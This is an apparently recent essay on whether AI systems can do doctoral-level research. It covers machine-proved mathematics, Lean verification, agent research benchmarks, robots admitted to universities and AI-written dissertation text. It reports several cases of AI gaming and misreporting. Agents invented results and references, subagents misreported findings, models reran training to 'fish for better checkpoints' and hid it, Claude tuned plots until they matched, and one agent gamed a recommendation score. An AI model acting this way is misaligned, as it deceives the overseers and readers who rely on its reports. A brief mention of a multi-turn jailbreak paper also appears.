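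Human experts were working on similar problems at the same time, and their progress gives a rough measure of the result. Dor Minzer, a professor at MIT, had spent seven years on such problems. A few months earlier, he and two doctoral students had proved a weaker relative of the conjecture, in which a value can match up to four others instead of exactly one. It implies that even if a map-like network can be coloured with three colours, finding a valid colouring is still NP-hard when any fixed number of extra colours is allowed. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how the three rushed to publish once rumours of OpenAI's proof reached them on 11 September. They posted 95 pages three days later, according to the Chinese site 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). OpenAI's model proved a stronger theorem than theirs, and a student who had helped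 prove even the weaker one would have had the core of an excellent thesis.

People contributed little to the October proofs beyond the questions and the earlier literature. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the average cost of a result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. They also noted that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the other prompts contained.

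The model had about 4,000 problems to try and produced results on 372, or roughly 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of those as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A doctoral student gets one problem, or a few, and a good supervisor picks ones that look solvable. A student who failed at nine out of ten problems would probably not finish. But these were major open problems, and anyone who solved even one of the best would be famous. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said of the release that for a human "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

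In December Google DeepMind published a result that involved a person more closely, a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Every whole number factors into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. With √−5 added to the whole numbers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. An object called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted what these groups look like on average for systems built from square roots of negative numbers. For any odd prime p, they predicted that a group has on average exactly 2 elements for which multiplying p copies of the element together gives the identity.

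Mathematicians had proved the case p = 3 in 1971, before Cohen and Lenstra stated the general conjecture. For p = 5, they could not even show that the average stays below some fixed limit. DeepMind's agents, running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved in a 191-page paper that it is exactly 2. Their only human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, an assistant professor at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that the agents generated the arguments themselves.

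One mathematician guiding a solver through a long project is closer to a doctorate than a single prompt is, and the paper is about as long as a thesis. The problem is less typical of a doctorate. Its best partial result had not improved since 2000, and few supervisors would give such a problem to a student who has to finish in a few years.

The 2026 proofs vary a good deal in originality, as doctoral theses do. The Unique Games proof rests on a new kind of code, but Yuen suspects that specialists in neighbouring fields already knew most of the tricks in the proof that went beyond his. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems, but still called them "deeply creative". Gowers remarks that plenty of perfectly good human mathematics consists of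 combining existing ideas.

These results also change what a doctoral student has to do. Supervisors have traditionally started students on gentle problems that nobody had got round to solving. Gowers argues that this no longer works if a model can solve such a problem in an afternoon, though students can use models too. A result that would have made a good thesis chapter in 2024 may not make one now, so any claim that a model has reached thesis level needs a date.

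### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians normally trust a proof after experts have read it, which can take months or years. The most important results of 2026 were checked faster using Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which the author spells out every step. A small program then confirms that each step follows from the accepted axioms and earlier steps. If the whole file passes, the theorem is true, however strange or badly written the proof looks to a person.

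The Unique Games proof and the main theorems of DeepMind's two papers passed this check. DeepMind's agents wrote the Lean code themselves and added no axioms. People used to need years to write such code for a large theorem. Claude produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, since a program can't detect that someone has proved the wrong theorem. Checking the statement takes much less reading than checking the proof. One of OpenAI's October papers, for example, takes 199 pages to rule out part of the region where the Riemann zeta function might have had zeros, which matters for how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of the result is only nine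 lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function.

Machine checking is the only practical way to verify the longest proofs. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem about those zeros, along with a more general version. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the Lean proof has 17.4 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days. Many AI proofs are too big for people to digest, which The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) gives as the general reason for machine checking.

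Only 42% of the problems in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, the company withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which a Lean check would catch. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in frontier mathematics.

A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Yuen says the Lean version of the proof in his own field gave him no understanding. He expected he could check the calculations in an afternoon, but he still wanted to know why anyone would think of that approach and what else it might prove. He also complains that the paper explains the routine parts at length but mentions the crucial step only briefly, as though it were obvious.

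The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who was Yuen's adviser and had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, had a similar first impression of that proof. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes messages in *The Mathocalypse* in which she calls the paper "impossible to read" without AI help and the new code "alien craziness". Proofs of this type write each possible solution as a long coded string, so that a checker who looks at only a few symbols will catch most attempts to cheat. According to Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Moshkovitz gave a three-hour talk about five weeks later explaining the new code and how it gets around the limits that had stopped earlier codes, but she did not reach the last major part of the proof. Other experts were still writing clearer versions.

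The Unique Games theorem is worth much more than a normal doctorate as mathematics, but the paper isn't written well enough for a good supervisor to let a student submit it. The writing seems fairly easy to fix, since people are already fixing it, and a model might do it with a few more prompts.

### A published paper that was wrong

Physics has no equivalent of Lean for checking results. In 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu announced that Physics Letters B had published his article, based on an original idea from GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim studied the article and concluded that the idea was wrong. Peter Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* quotes Oppenheim's warning about papers that "pass peer review because they look technically correct".

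Physicists disagreed about how bad the paper was. Woit reports that Oppenheim considered it nonsense. Sabine Hossenfelder, another physicist, replied in the comments that "nonsense" was somewhat harsh and not what Oppenheim had meant, though she hadn't read the paper in detail. She thought GPT had become quite good at physics but still tended to guess at mathematics instead of calculating. Another reader said the flaw was that the paper sets out to show one thing and then applies a test for something else.

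A mistake like that is hard to spot, because each calculation can be correct while the argument fails. Work containing one can also meet the official British standard for a doctorate, which requires work that would satisfy peer reviewers, as Hsu's article did. Hsu, who has a doctorate himself, and at least one reviewer missed what Oppenheim later found. Schwartz caught a comparable error in Claude's central formula before publication, but only because he knew the subject well and spent hours on it.

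### Why checkable fields came first

Automatic checking helps a model both in training and in use. An older OpenAI page on formal mathematics describes the training. The researchers gathered problems of varying difficulty without their proofs. A weak model proved a few of the easy ones, and the checker confirmed which attempts were right. The researchers then retrained the model on the new proofs and let it try again. After eight rounds, it was far better than at the start. OpenAI compares this to games, where a program can also tell who has won. Nobody has to supply the right answers, so the process can continue past what people already know.

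A checker lets researchers make thousands of attempts and discard the failures with little effort. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems because, at least where a Lean proof existed, nobody had to read every paper to find the good ones. Someone who made 4,000 attempts at problems in theoretical physics would need thousands of experts like Oppenheim to check them.

Schwartz could partly check Claude's formulas by comparing them with a computer simulation. But Claude also made the plots that showed the comparison and adjusted them until the two agreed, which made the check much less useful. An agent can't do this with Lean, because changing the write-up doesn't change whether the steps of a proof follow.

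Mathematical problems also tend to be stated exactly, so the model can start work without deciding what would count as an answer. Schwartz describes theoretical physics as more nebulous, with more depending on intuition and on choosing the right approximation. Laboratory science adds another obstacle because somebody has to make the measurements. He points out that Claude cannot determine what is in a human cell by computation alone. He advises students who want a scientific career to consider experimental work, which can involve manual tasks such as tightening a bolt by feel inside a vacuum chamber.

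## Can an agent carry a research project through alone?

In most of the recent mathematical work, the model received an exactly stated problem and only had to solve it. A researcher running a whole project also has to decide what to try, which experiments would settle the question and when to give up on an approach. Most tests of whether agents can do this use machine learning, the branch of computer science that produced language models, because its experiments consist of running code.

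Grading an agent's research is harder than setting the task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual methods. Either a program scores the agent's work automatically, or the developers submit the agent's paper to a conference whose reviewers don't know who wrote it. The paper introduces a third method, the shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result.

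### Tasks with an automatic score

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built an automatically scored test from five papers that leading AI conferences had selected as highlights in 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code but kept the data, the scoring program and the baselines, the older methods that the new one had beaten. The agent had to invent its own method that beat the baselines. In one task, it had 12 hours and $10 of model use to find a better way to split materials science texts into the pieces a language model reads. Researchers had already solved each problem, so an agent's failure doesn't mean that the problem was unsolvable.

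An agent running on GPT-5 tried each of the five tasks three times. It beat the baselines in only one of the 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the paper's published method. Each task had sub-tasks, usually further datasets or settings on which to try the method, and the agent completed 26.5% of these on average. Its scores stopped improving after about nine hours. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

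One success in 15 is a poor rate, but a doctoral student needs only a few good results, and an automatic score, like a Lean check, shows which attempts succeeded.

Amazon has used this approach on a real product. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents ran more than 220 experiments on the company's book recommendations. An agent changes the program that trains the recommendation model, runs it, and keeps the change if the score goes up. In one of the two systems, the score was how often six suggested books included the customer's next purchase. Engineers had got this to 3.79% with four weeks of work, and the agents raised it to about 6.9%.

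The agents also wasted a lot of effort. At least six times, they trained one model for 100 passes through the data, although they had been told that this did not work and not to try it again. Some spent run after run on tiny changes that made no real difference. Chandran and colleagues got better results from the more expensive system by adding an agent that checked code before each run and another that suggested a new direction when progress stalled.

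In the other system, which sorted books into nested groups, an agent found that it could raise its score by making the groups so small that customers could not have browsed them. People had to add new rules and another measure. The agent never questioned whether the score measured the right thing. Deciding what to measure is part of a doctoral student's job, but the designer of an automatically scored test has already made that decision.

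More computing time doesn't remove this limitation. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 153 attempts by 18 models at a contest to train a small language model faster, some lasting eight days. The company was not convinced that the winning methods would be useful for training real models. A newer benchmark, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), leaves more decisions to the agent, which has 12 hours to develop its own experiments and measures. *FrontierML* reports that all five models tested fell below the target on its 25 challenges.

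### Papers under blind peer review

Peer reviewers can judge a paper even when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Kirgis and colleagues report that two AI systems had papers pass peer review in 2025. AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana, produced three manuscripts for a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Workshops are side events that usually accept papers more readily than the main conference.

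Zochi, an agent from the company Intology, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The paper presented an automated way to get language models to break their safety rules over several messages. People helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the reviewers, so the paper was not entirely Zochi's work.

These successes seem important because satisfying peer reviewers is part of the British standard for a doctorate, but acceptance depends heavily on who the reviewers are. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

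Those two figures are consistent because conferences reject most papers. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree about 25, then each accepts 12 or 13 that the other rejects, about half of its list. Most of their agreement is on papers they both reject.

A developer can exploit this randomness by submitting many papers and announcing only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a one in ten chance of acceptance, twenty of them have an 88% chance of producing at least one acceptance. Sakana's result is easier to interpret than most because the company disclosed all three submissions. If readers don't know how many papers were submitted, they can infer very little from an acceptance about how often a system produces good research.

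In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 papers for about $9 each. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 areas of computer science, from operating systems to computer vision. The agents chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote up the results, with only short guidelines to follow.

An automated reviewer then read the manuscripts, without seeing the code or data, and scored them from 0 to 10. Papers by Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for its models, averaged 5.45, between the reviewer's averages for human papers that ICLR had accepted (5.59) and rejected (5.34). These scores are weak evidence that Claude Code's papers were as good as a typical submission, because the automated reviewer barely separated accepted papers from rejected ones. Its scores for the two groups differed by only 0.25 points, while human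 reviewers' scores differed by 1.52.

Zhang and colleagues next compared the papers with the files behind them. Two of the researchers inspected each paper together, looking for reported numbers that did not match the experiments and references that did not exist.

| Agent and model | Score from manuscript alone | Papers with results that did not match the files | Papers with invented references |
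|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 4.24 | 77% | 72% |

Codex was by far the most honest of the three but scored lower than Claude Code. Its most common fault was running experiments too small to support a conclusion, often with one small dataset and one model. Average scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points when AI reviewers could also see the code and logs. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

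Blind reviewers at a conference are in much the same position as the automated reviewer. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line, and they have only a few hours. They could easily miss the fact that an experiment never took place. A doctoral supervisor who sees the student's data every week is much more likely to notice.

### Two shadow evaluations

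A shadow evaluation also gives the agent an open research question, but the reviewers have spent months working on that question themselves. The agent can't look up the findings or remember them from training, because the paper reporting them isn't public. Kirgis and colleagues ran two of these evaluations, using papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026.

The Personas paper is about the stable patterns of behaviour that make up a language model's character. The agent had to find out whether researchers can break these patterns into separate traits, and measure and control each trait by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models give no warning when new data differ from their examples and their accuracy drops. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when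 accuracy drops, not merely when the data look different, and that uses some feature specific to this kind of model.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, rented processors for experiments and full web access. It could pass work to subagents (copies of the model with their own instructions) and check its remaining time and money. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the finished PDF. People intervened three times: to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

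The human authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the agent's Personas paper got a 2 ("reject") and its TabPFN paper got a 1 ("strong reject"). The highest mark on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for the Personas paper's originality. Before the runs, twelve collaborators had estimated the chance of a weak accept or better, with a median of 30%.

The agents handled the engineering much better than the collaborators had expected. They ran hundreds of experiments and, except for the OpenClaw bug, solved every technical problem, including a missing directory that kept crashing four rented machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had thought the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas resembled those the human authors had started with. The literature review impressed the reviewers, although both papers cited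 far fewer works than the originals.

The agents were also fairly honest. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. The Personas agent also produced a minor finding that interested its reviewer. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have that effect.

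Kirgis and colleagues attribute the rejections to five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what makes a result publishable. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".
- They responded to criticism without much creativity. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later, such as the hand-picked traits in the Personas paper. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
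- They did not start again when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent had rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It then stayed with its negative result, though it still had more than a hundred hours.
- They had little sense of their resources. Both spent less than half of their model credits, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before a deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again.
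- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Both agents fell short of the British requirement that a doctoral candidate adjust a project when problems come up. Each began with its most ambitious idea, tried it on a small or artificial dataset, and took a weak result as proof that the idea was wrong. It then moved on to a less ambitious idea and did the same. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A good supervisor would probably have told it to run a larger experiment.

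The cause is less clear. Some of the study's co-authors blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became locked into an early belief or reasoned badly. The agents may also be poor at learning from experience during a project. Kirgis and colleagues mention that the research group Epoch AI had Opus 4.8 and two other frontier models play a complex board game 30 times. The models could keep notes on what they learned, but they didn't get better at the game.

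More AI reviewing probably wouldn't have fixed the papers. The agent's own reviewer was right not to accept any draft in about fifteen rounds, but it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agent treated them all alike. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

### A different model and scaffold

Before the main runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, using records from two pilot runs. It drew broad conclusions from a single example and made sweeping changes that didn't fix the underlying problems. Letting Opus 4.8 reason for longer did help. In the pilots, it had worked without extended reasoning and written much worse papers.

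To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. If Sol stopped while it still had time and money, a program restarted it with a new review of its draft. Sol improved on the earlier run in one important way. It tested its ideas on real data that had shifted over time or between settings, while Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

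Otherwise, Sol failed in familiar ways. Its experiments were too small, and its paper made no new contribution. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite direction from Opus. It spent most of the $3,000 in just over two days, mainly on trying ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing and almost 100 hours unused. Since these problems also appeared with another company's model and scaffold, OpenClaw is unlikely to have caused most of them.

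### How much two rejections prove

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not blind. They knew an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, said it "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he wouldn't include this in a real review. The agent had seen only the research question, so it could hardly have known what that point was.

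Members of the core team had also argued publicly, as they disclose, that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely soon. Someone with the opposite view might have chosen other papers or interpreted the records differently. But some of the worst faults don't depend much on the grader. For example, the Personas paper had no graphs of its results in the main text, and a few failed signals can't show that every possible signal fails.

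The study also lacks a human comparison. A doctoral student with six days and no supervisor would probably fail as well, and the original authors took months. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that extra time would have changed the outcome, because the Opus agents left so much of their money unspent and settled on their approaches so early. This seems right for those two runs, although a student who is stuck after a week often gets unstuck by talking to someone. The agents also had to hand in something, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result.

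Kirgis and colleagues point to a similar study in the natural sciences by Mohammed Ahmed and others, whose title begins "Real science is harder than benchmarks". Specialised AI systems wrote full papers, and experts compared each one with a published human study. The experts had not written the human studies, which removes one source of bias. But a published study may already be in a model's training data, so this design gives weaker evidence that a system found something for itself.

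### What newer models have fixed

Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI has run a related test, InnovationEval, which also starts from a paper that the model hasn't seen but scores the result by measurement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval's early results from October.

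The human paper in that test introduced a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time, and no internet access, to invent a technique that improved on a strong baseline by as much as the human paper's did. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human paper's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown and excluded the gains from repeated runs, which reduced the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

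Both models also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make a useless method look better, and the records show that they knew this would be misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The agents in the shadow evaluations had reported their negative results openly. The newer models may be less honest, but they also had a target number to beat, which a lucky run could help them do. The shadow evaluations had no such target.

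Fable 5's failure may reflect Anthropic's decision to limit that model's abilities in frontier AI research, but this restriction can't explain Sol's result. The sample is also even smaller, at one paper instead of two.

Epoch then tried two later models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Both had probably been trained on the human paper, so they only had to make the technique work, not invent it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, but didn't mention where it came from. Fable 5.1 also began to build it but gave up after several bad experiments. That was clearly too soon, because the technique does work. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, nobody could be sure that the abandoned ideas would have worked.

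Epoch has also tested models on its own everyday work, such as planning research projects, running pilot experiments, analysing data and designing graphics. Its staff marked the results against the standards they apply to human employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

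Every one of those pieces of work would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that a model can do 65% of the job. But Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and the staff now partly automate it.

The next round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of model capabilities.

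Newer models avoid some of these failures, but probably not the ones that matter most for a doctorate. Owen and Bye report that recent models score far better than models of a year earlier would have. Sol used real data where Opus had not, and no report on the later tests describes agents stopping with most of their budget unspent. But models from the autumn of 2026 still have trouble judging results and still give up on good ideas too early. There is less evidence about whether newer agents forget instructions given at the start, because Epoch's tasks are shorter than a six-day project and leave less time for forgetting.

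Newer models do speed up research that people direct. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot by the evaluation group METR in which people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The task was to make a training program run faster, and a person was there to notice when an attempt was making no progress.

Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic has also cited Claude's rising success rate in "open-ended" coding sessions as evidence of progress towards AI that improves itself. Other language models judged whether those sessions succeeded. The automated reviewer in Zhang and colleagues' study could hardly tell accepted papers from rejected ones, so people need to check such ratings before they can count as evidence of research ability.

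A general lack of creativity doesn't explain the remaining failures very well, since in the same autumn an OpenAI model invented a new kind of code to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. The difference may be that failed experiments are harder to interpret than failed proofs. A gap in a proof means that the argument needs repair, but a bad experimental result can mean that the idea is wrong, that the dataset is too small or that the program has a bug. The agents often guessed the cause too quickly.

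## Would a university admit a machine and accept its dissertation?

An agent that finished a good research project would still not have a doctorate, because only a university can award one. The university must register the candidate and accept the dissertation as the candidate's own work, and its examiners must approve the candidate's answers in the defence. A few universities have already registered machines as students.

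### Machines that universities have taken in

In autumn 2017, Notre Dame de Namur University in California let a robot called Bina48 take a philosophy course about love. Hanson Robotics had modelled the robot's appearance and personality on a real woman, Bina Aspen. Inside Higher Ed reports that it joined class discussions over Skype, gave a presentation with a student partner and debated students from the US Military Academy on the use of nonlethal weapons. A former mayor of the town judged Bina48 and its classmates the winners.

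People did a lot to make this possible. William Barry, who taught the course, had hosted the robot as a guest speaker for several years and worked with its developers to prepare it. When a topic came up, it searched its "mind files", a store of general knowledge and course material. Axios' *This robot went to college* reports a grade of "superior quality" for the 16-week course, while Inside Higher Ed mentions a certificate of participation signed by the provost. The certificate was probably the formal result, since the university planned to take Bina48 only as a guest student in Barry's next course, on robot ethics. Neither report mentions credit towards a degree.

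In February 2025 the University of Applied Arts Vienna accepted an AI program called Flynn into its digital art programme. Two students there, Chiara Kristler and Marcin Ratajczyk, had built Flynn from existing tools: a language model, a voice generator, an image generator and a database that serves as its memory. *This AI successfully applied to become an art student* (Min, 2025) reports that Flynn went through the standard application process, with a portfolio, an interview and a suitability test. Liz Haas, the head of the department, said the university had no written rule that students must be human, "because nobody gave that a thought".

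Flynn started attending selected classes in March 2025, before it officially enrolled that autumn. Somebody had to set it up on a laptop for every class, and it spoke only when prompted because its makers expected it to take over the conversation otherwise. Wu (2025), in *Meet Flynn*, reports that its makers also select among the images it generates and adjust the instructions and preferences in its memory. This is substantial help in an art degree, where choosing what to show is part of the work. Flynn's teachers said it would get grades and could, in theory, progress to a diploma, but there seems to be no public record of any grades. According to Meer's *Between code and care*, Flynn has had an exhibition at the Francisco Carolinum, an Austrian museum, with large diagrams as self-portraits and a video essay.

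Only one of the three machines has entered a doctoral programme. In July 2025 the Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted Xueba 01, a humanoid robot, at a ceremony during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The admission letter gives it a place on a full-time, four-year doctorate in drama and film. It studies the movements, routines and performance techniques of traditional Chinese opera.

Xinhua's *China's first robot PhD student embarks on artistic AI journey* (2025) describes two human teams doing much of the work. Engineers at the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology, which developed the robot, record human performers with motion capture and train it on the recordings. At the academy, its co-supervisor Yang Qingqing explains a character's background and motives, and the robot generates proposals for how to play the part. In September 2025 it could "sing" pieces from three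 kinds of opera, but Li Qingdu, its other supervisor, said its movements "still lack smoothness and aesthetic appeal".

The admission is less ordinary than the letter suggests. 朱 (2025), who interviewed Yang for a Shanghai newspaper, reports that the robot's admission number is virtual and that the academy's graduate department counts the doctorate as a teaching-reform project. The robot also will not connect to any general-purpose model, because such models can make things up, so we will learn very little about frontier models even if Xueba 01 graduates.

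The four-year programme began in September 2025 and should end in 2029. The academy doesn't seem to have published anything about the robot's examinations or thesis. In August 2026 the academy staged a musical with robots performing alongside human actors, as Ren (2026) reported in *China Education Daily*. It is unclear whether Xueba 01 was in the cast.

All three machines had supporters inside the university before they applied. Barry suggested the course to Bina48, Flynn's makers were already students in the department, and the two Shanghai universities launched Xueba 01's programme together. If Anika Meier, a lecturer in Vienna, is right that Flynn doesn't take a place from a human student, none of the three had to compete with human applicants either. These cases are therefore good evidence that a university can admit a machine when its staff want to, but poor evidence that a machine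 could win a place on merit. Reportedly, none of the three has earned a degree.

### A 400-page dissertation in four days

A machine could also write a dissertation without enrolling. Andrew Maynard, who directs the Future of Being Human initiative at Arizona State University, tried this in early 2025 with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports on what it finds. He had used it for fairly short reports and papers and wanted to see how much more it could do. After four days he was finishing the formatting of a 400-page dissertation. He writes in *Can AI write your PhD dissertation for you?* that "for all its flaws", it "blew me away".

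This is one professor's first impression, and no committee examined the dissertation. Its length proves little, since length is the easiest part of a thesis for a language model to produce.

It is harder to say whether the dissertation contained anything new. A tool that works from published sources can't do laboratory work or interview anyone. The British standard accepts "other advanced scholarship" in place of original research, so a dissertation based entirely on reading could qualify, but it would still have to create new knowledge. Agents can now run their own experiments, so a similar attempt today wouldn't need to rely on other people's results. But the two rejections in the shadow evaluations suggest that it would still struggle to produce a publishable finding.

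### AI writing in human dissertations

Universities have meanwhile accepted thousands of dissertations that contain AI-written text, with a human student's name on the cover. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, measured how common this is in American science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They collected the dissertations of about 226,000 people who graduated between 2019 and May 2026, which is close to all of them. The study then worked as follows:

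1. They ran every abstract through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text.
2. They ran a random sample of complete dissertations through it too, spread across fields and years, and confirmed that an AI-written abstract is a good sign of AI writing in the rest.
3. They searched the full text of nearly all the dissertations for statements that acknowledge the use of AI.
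4. They matched the graduates to their LinkedIn profiles to see what jobs they took.

Pangram, an AI detector, found no AI writing in abstracts from before 2023. The share of abstracts with AI writing was 1.7% in 2023, 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026, according to 李 (2026), in *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界*, a Chinese report on Nature's coverage of the study. The share was highest in mathematics and computer science, at 36%. The same team later analysed philosophy dissertations for Weinberg (2026), in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, and found that the share rose from 1.3% in 2024 to 7.8% in 2025. It was 11.1% among the 2026 dissertations analysed so far, which are about a quarter of the number expected for the year.

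The detector Pangram seems to rarely flag human writing as AI-written. It flagged almost no dissertations from 2019, when hardly any student could have used a language model to write one and most flags would therefore have been false alarms. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts.

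Pangram misses AI-written text far more often than it wrongly flags human text. When the researchers had language models rewrite human abstracts, Pangram labelled 26.5% of the rewrites in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences as fully human. For one model, Muse-Glimmer, it missed about four in five. If Pangram also missed a third of the AI-written abstracts in real dissertations, the true figure for 2026 would be about 44% instead of 29%. This is only a rough illustration, because nobody knows which models the students used or how they used them.

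The 29% doesn't show how much of the research AI did, or in how many dissertations. Gross told Nature that Pangram had judged 90% of the flagged abstracts to be entirely AI-generated, but Pangram also flagged most of the rewritten abstracts in the detector test, which described research by people. A student who does four years of laboratory work, drafts an abstract and asks a model to improve the English could get the same label as one who asked a model for the whole thesis. Gross and colleagues found more AI writing among students from non-English-speaking countries, which is at least partly consistent with students using AI to improve their English. Weinberg also points out that the figures don't show how students used AI, and that some uses may be unobjectionable.

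Professional researchers write with AI too. *How do we know if writing is AI?* reports Goldsmith-Pinkham's (2026) finding that the AI detector Pangram flagged at least one 300-word passage in almost half of the economics papers on arXiv and in about a quarter of National Bureau of Economic Research working papers. Gross and colleagues disclose that Claude Fable 5.1 drafted parts of their own paper, which they then heavily revised.

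Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations acknowledge any use of AI. Even if all of those dissertations contain AI writing, only about one in six of the students who submitted AI writing would have disclosed it.

Gross and colleagues worry mainly about what students may fail to learn. When researchers have to write an argument down precisely, they often discover that it doesn't work, and a student who leaves the writing to a model may never get that practice. Among graduates who had also done their first degree in the US, those with AI-written abstracts were 17% less likely to go into academic jobs and 16% more likely to go into industry. The study can't show that AI use caused these differences. Gross suggests that students who already plan to leave academia may use AI more freely because they don't expect anyone to judge them by their thesis.

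These students graduated, so AI-written prose evidently does not stop a university from accepting a dissertation, at least when a person submits it and the examiners either don't notice or don't mind.

### The oral defence

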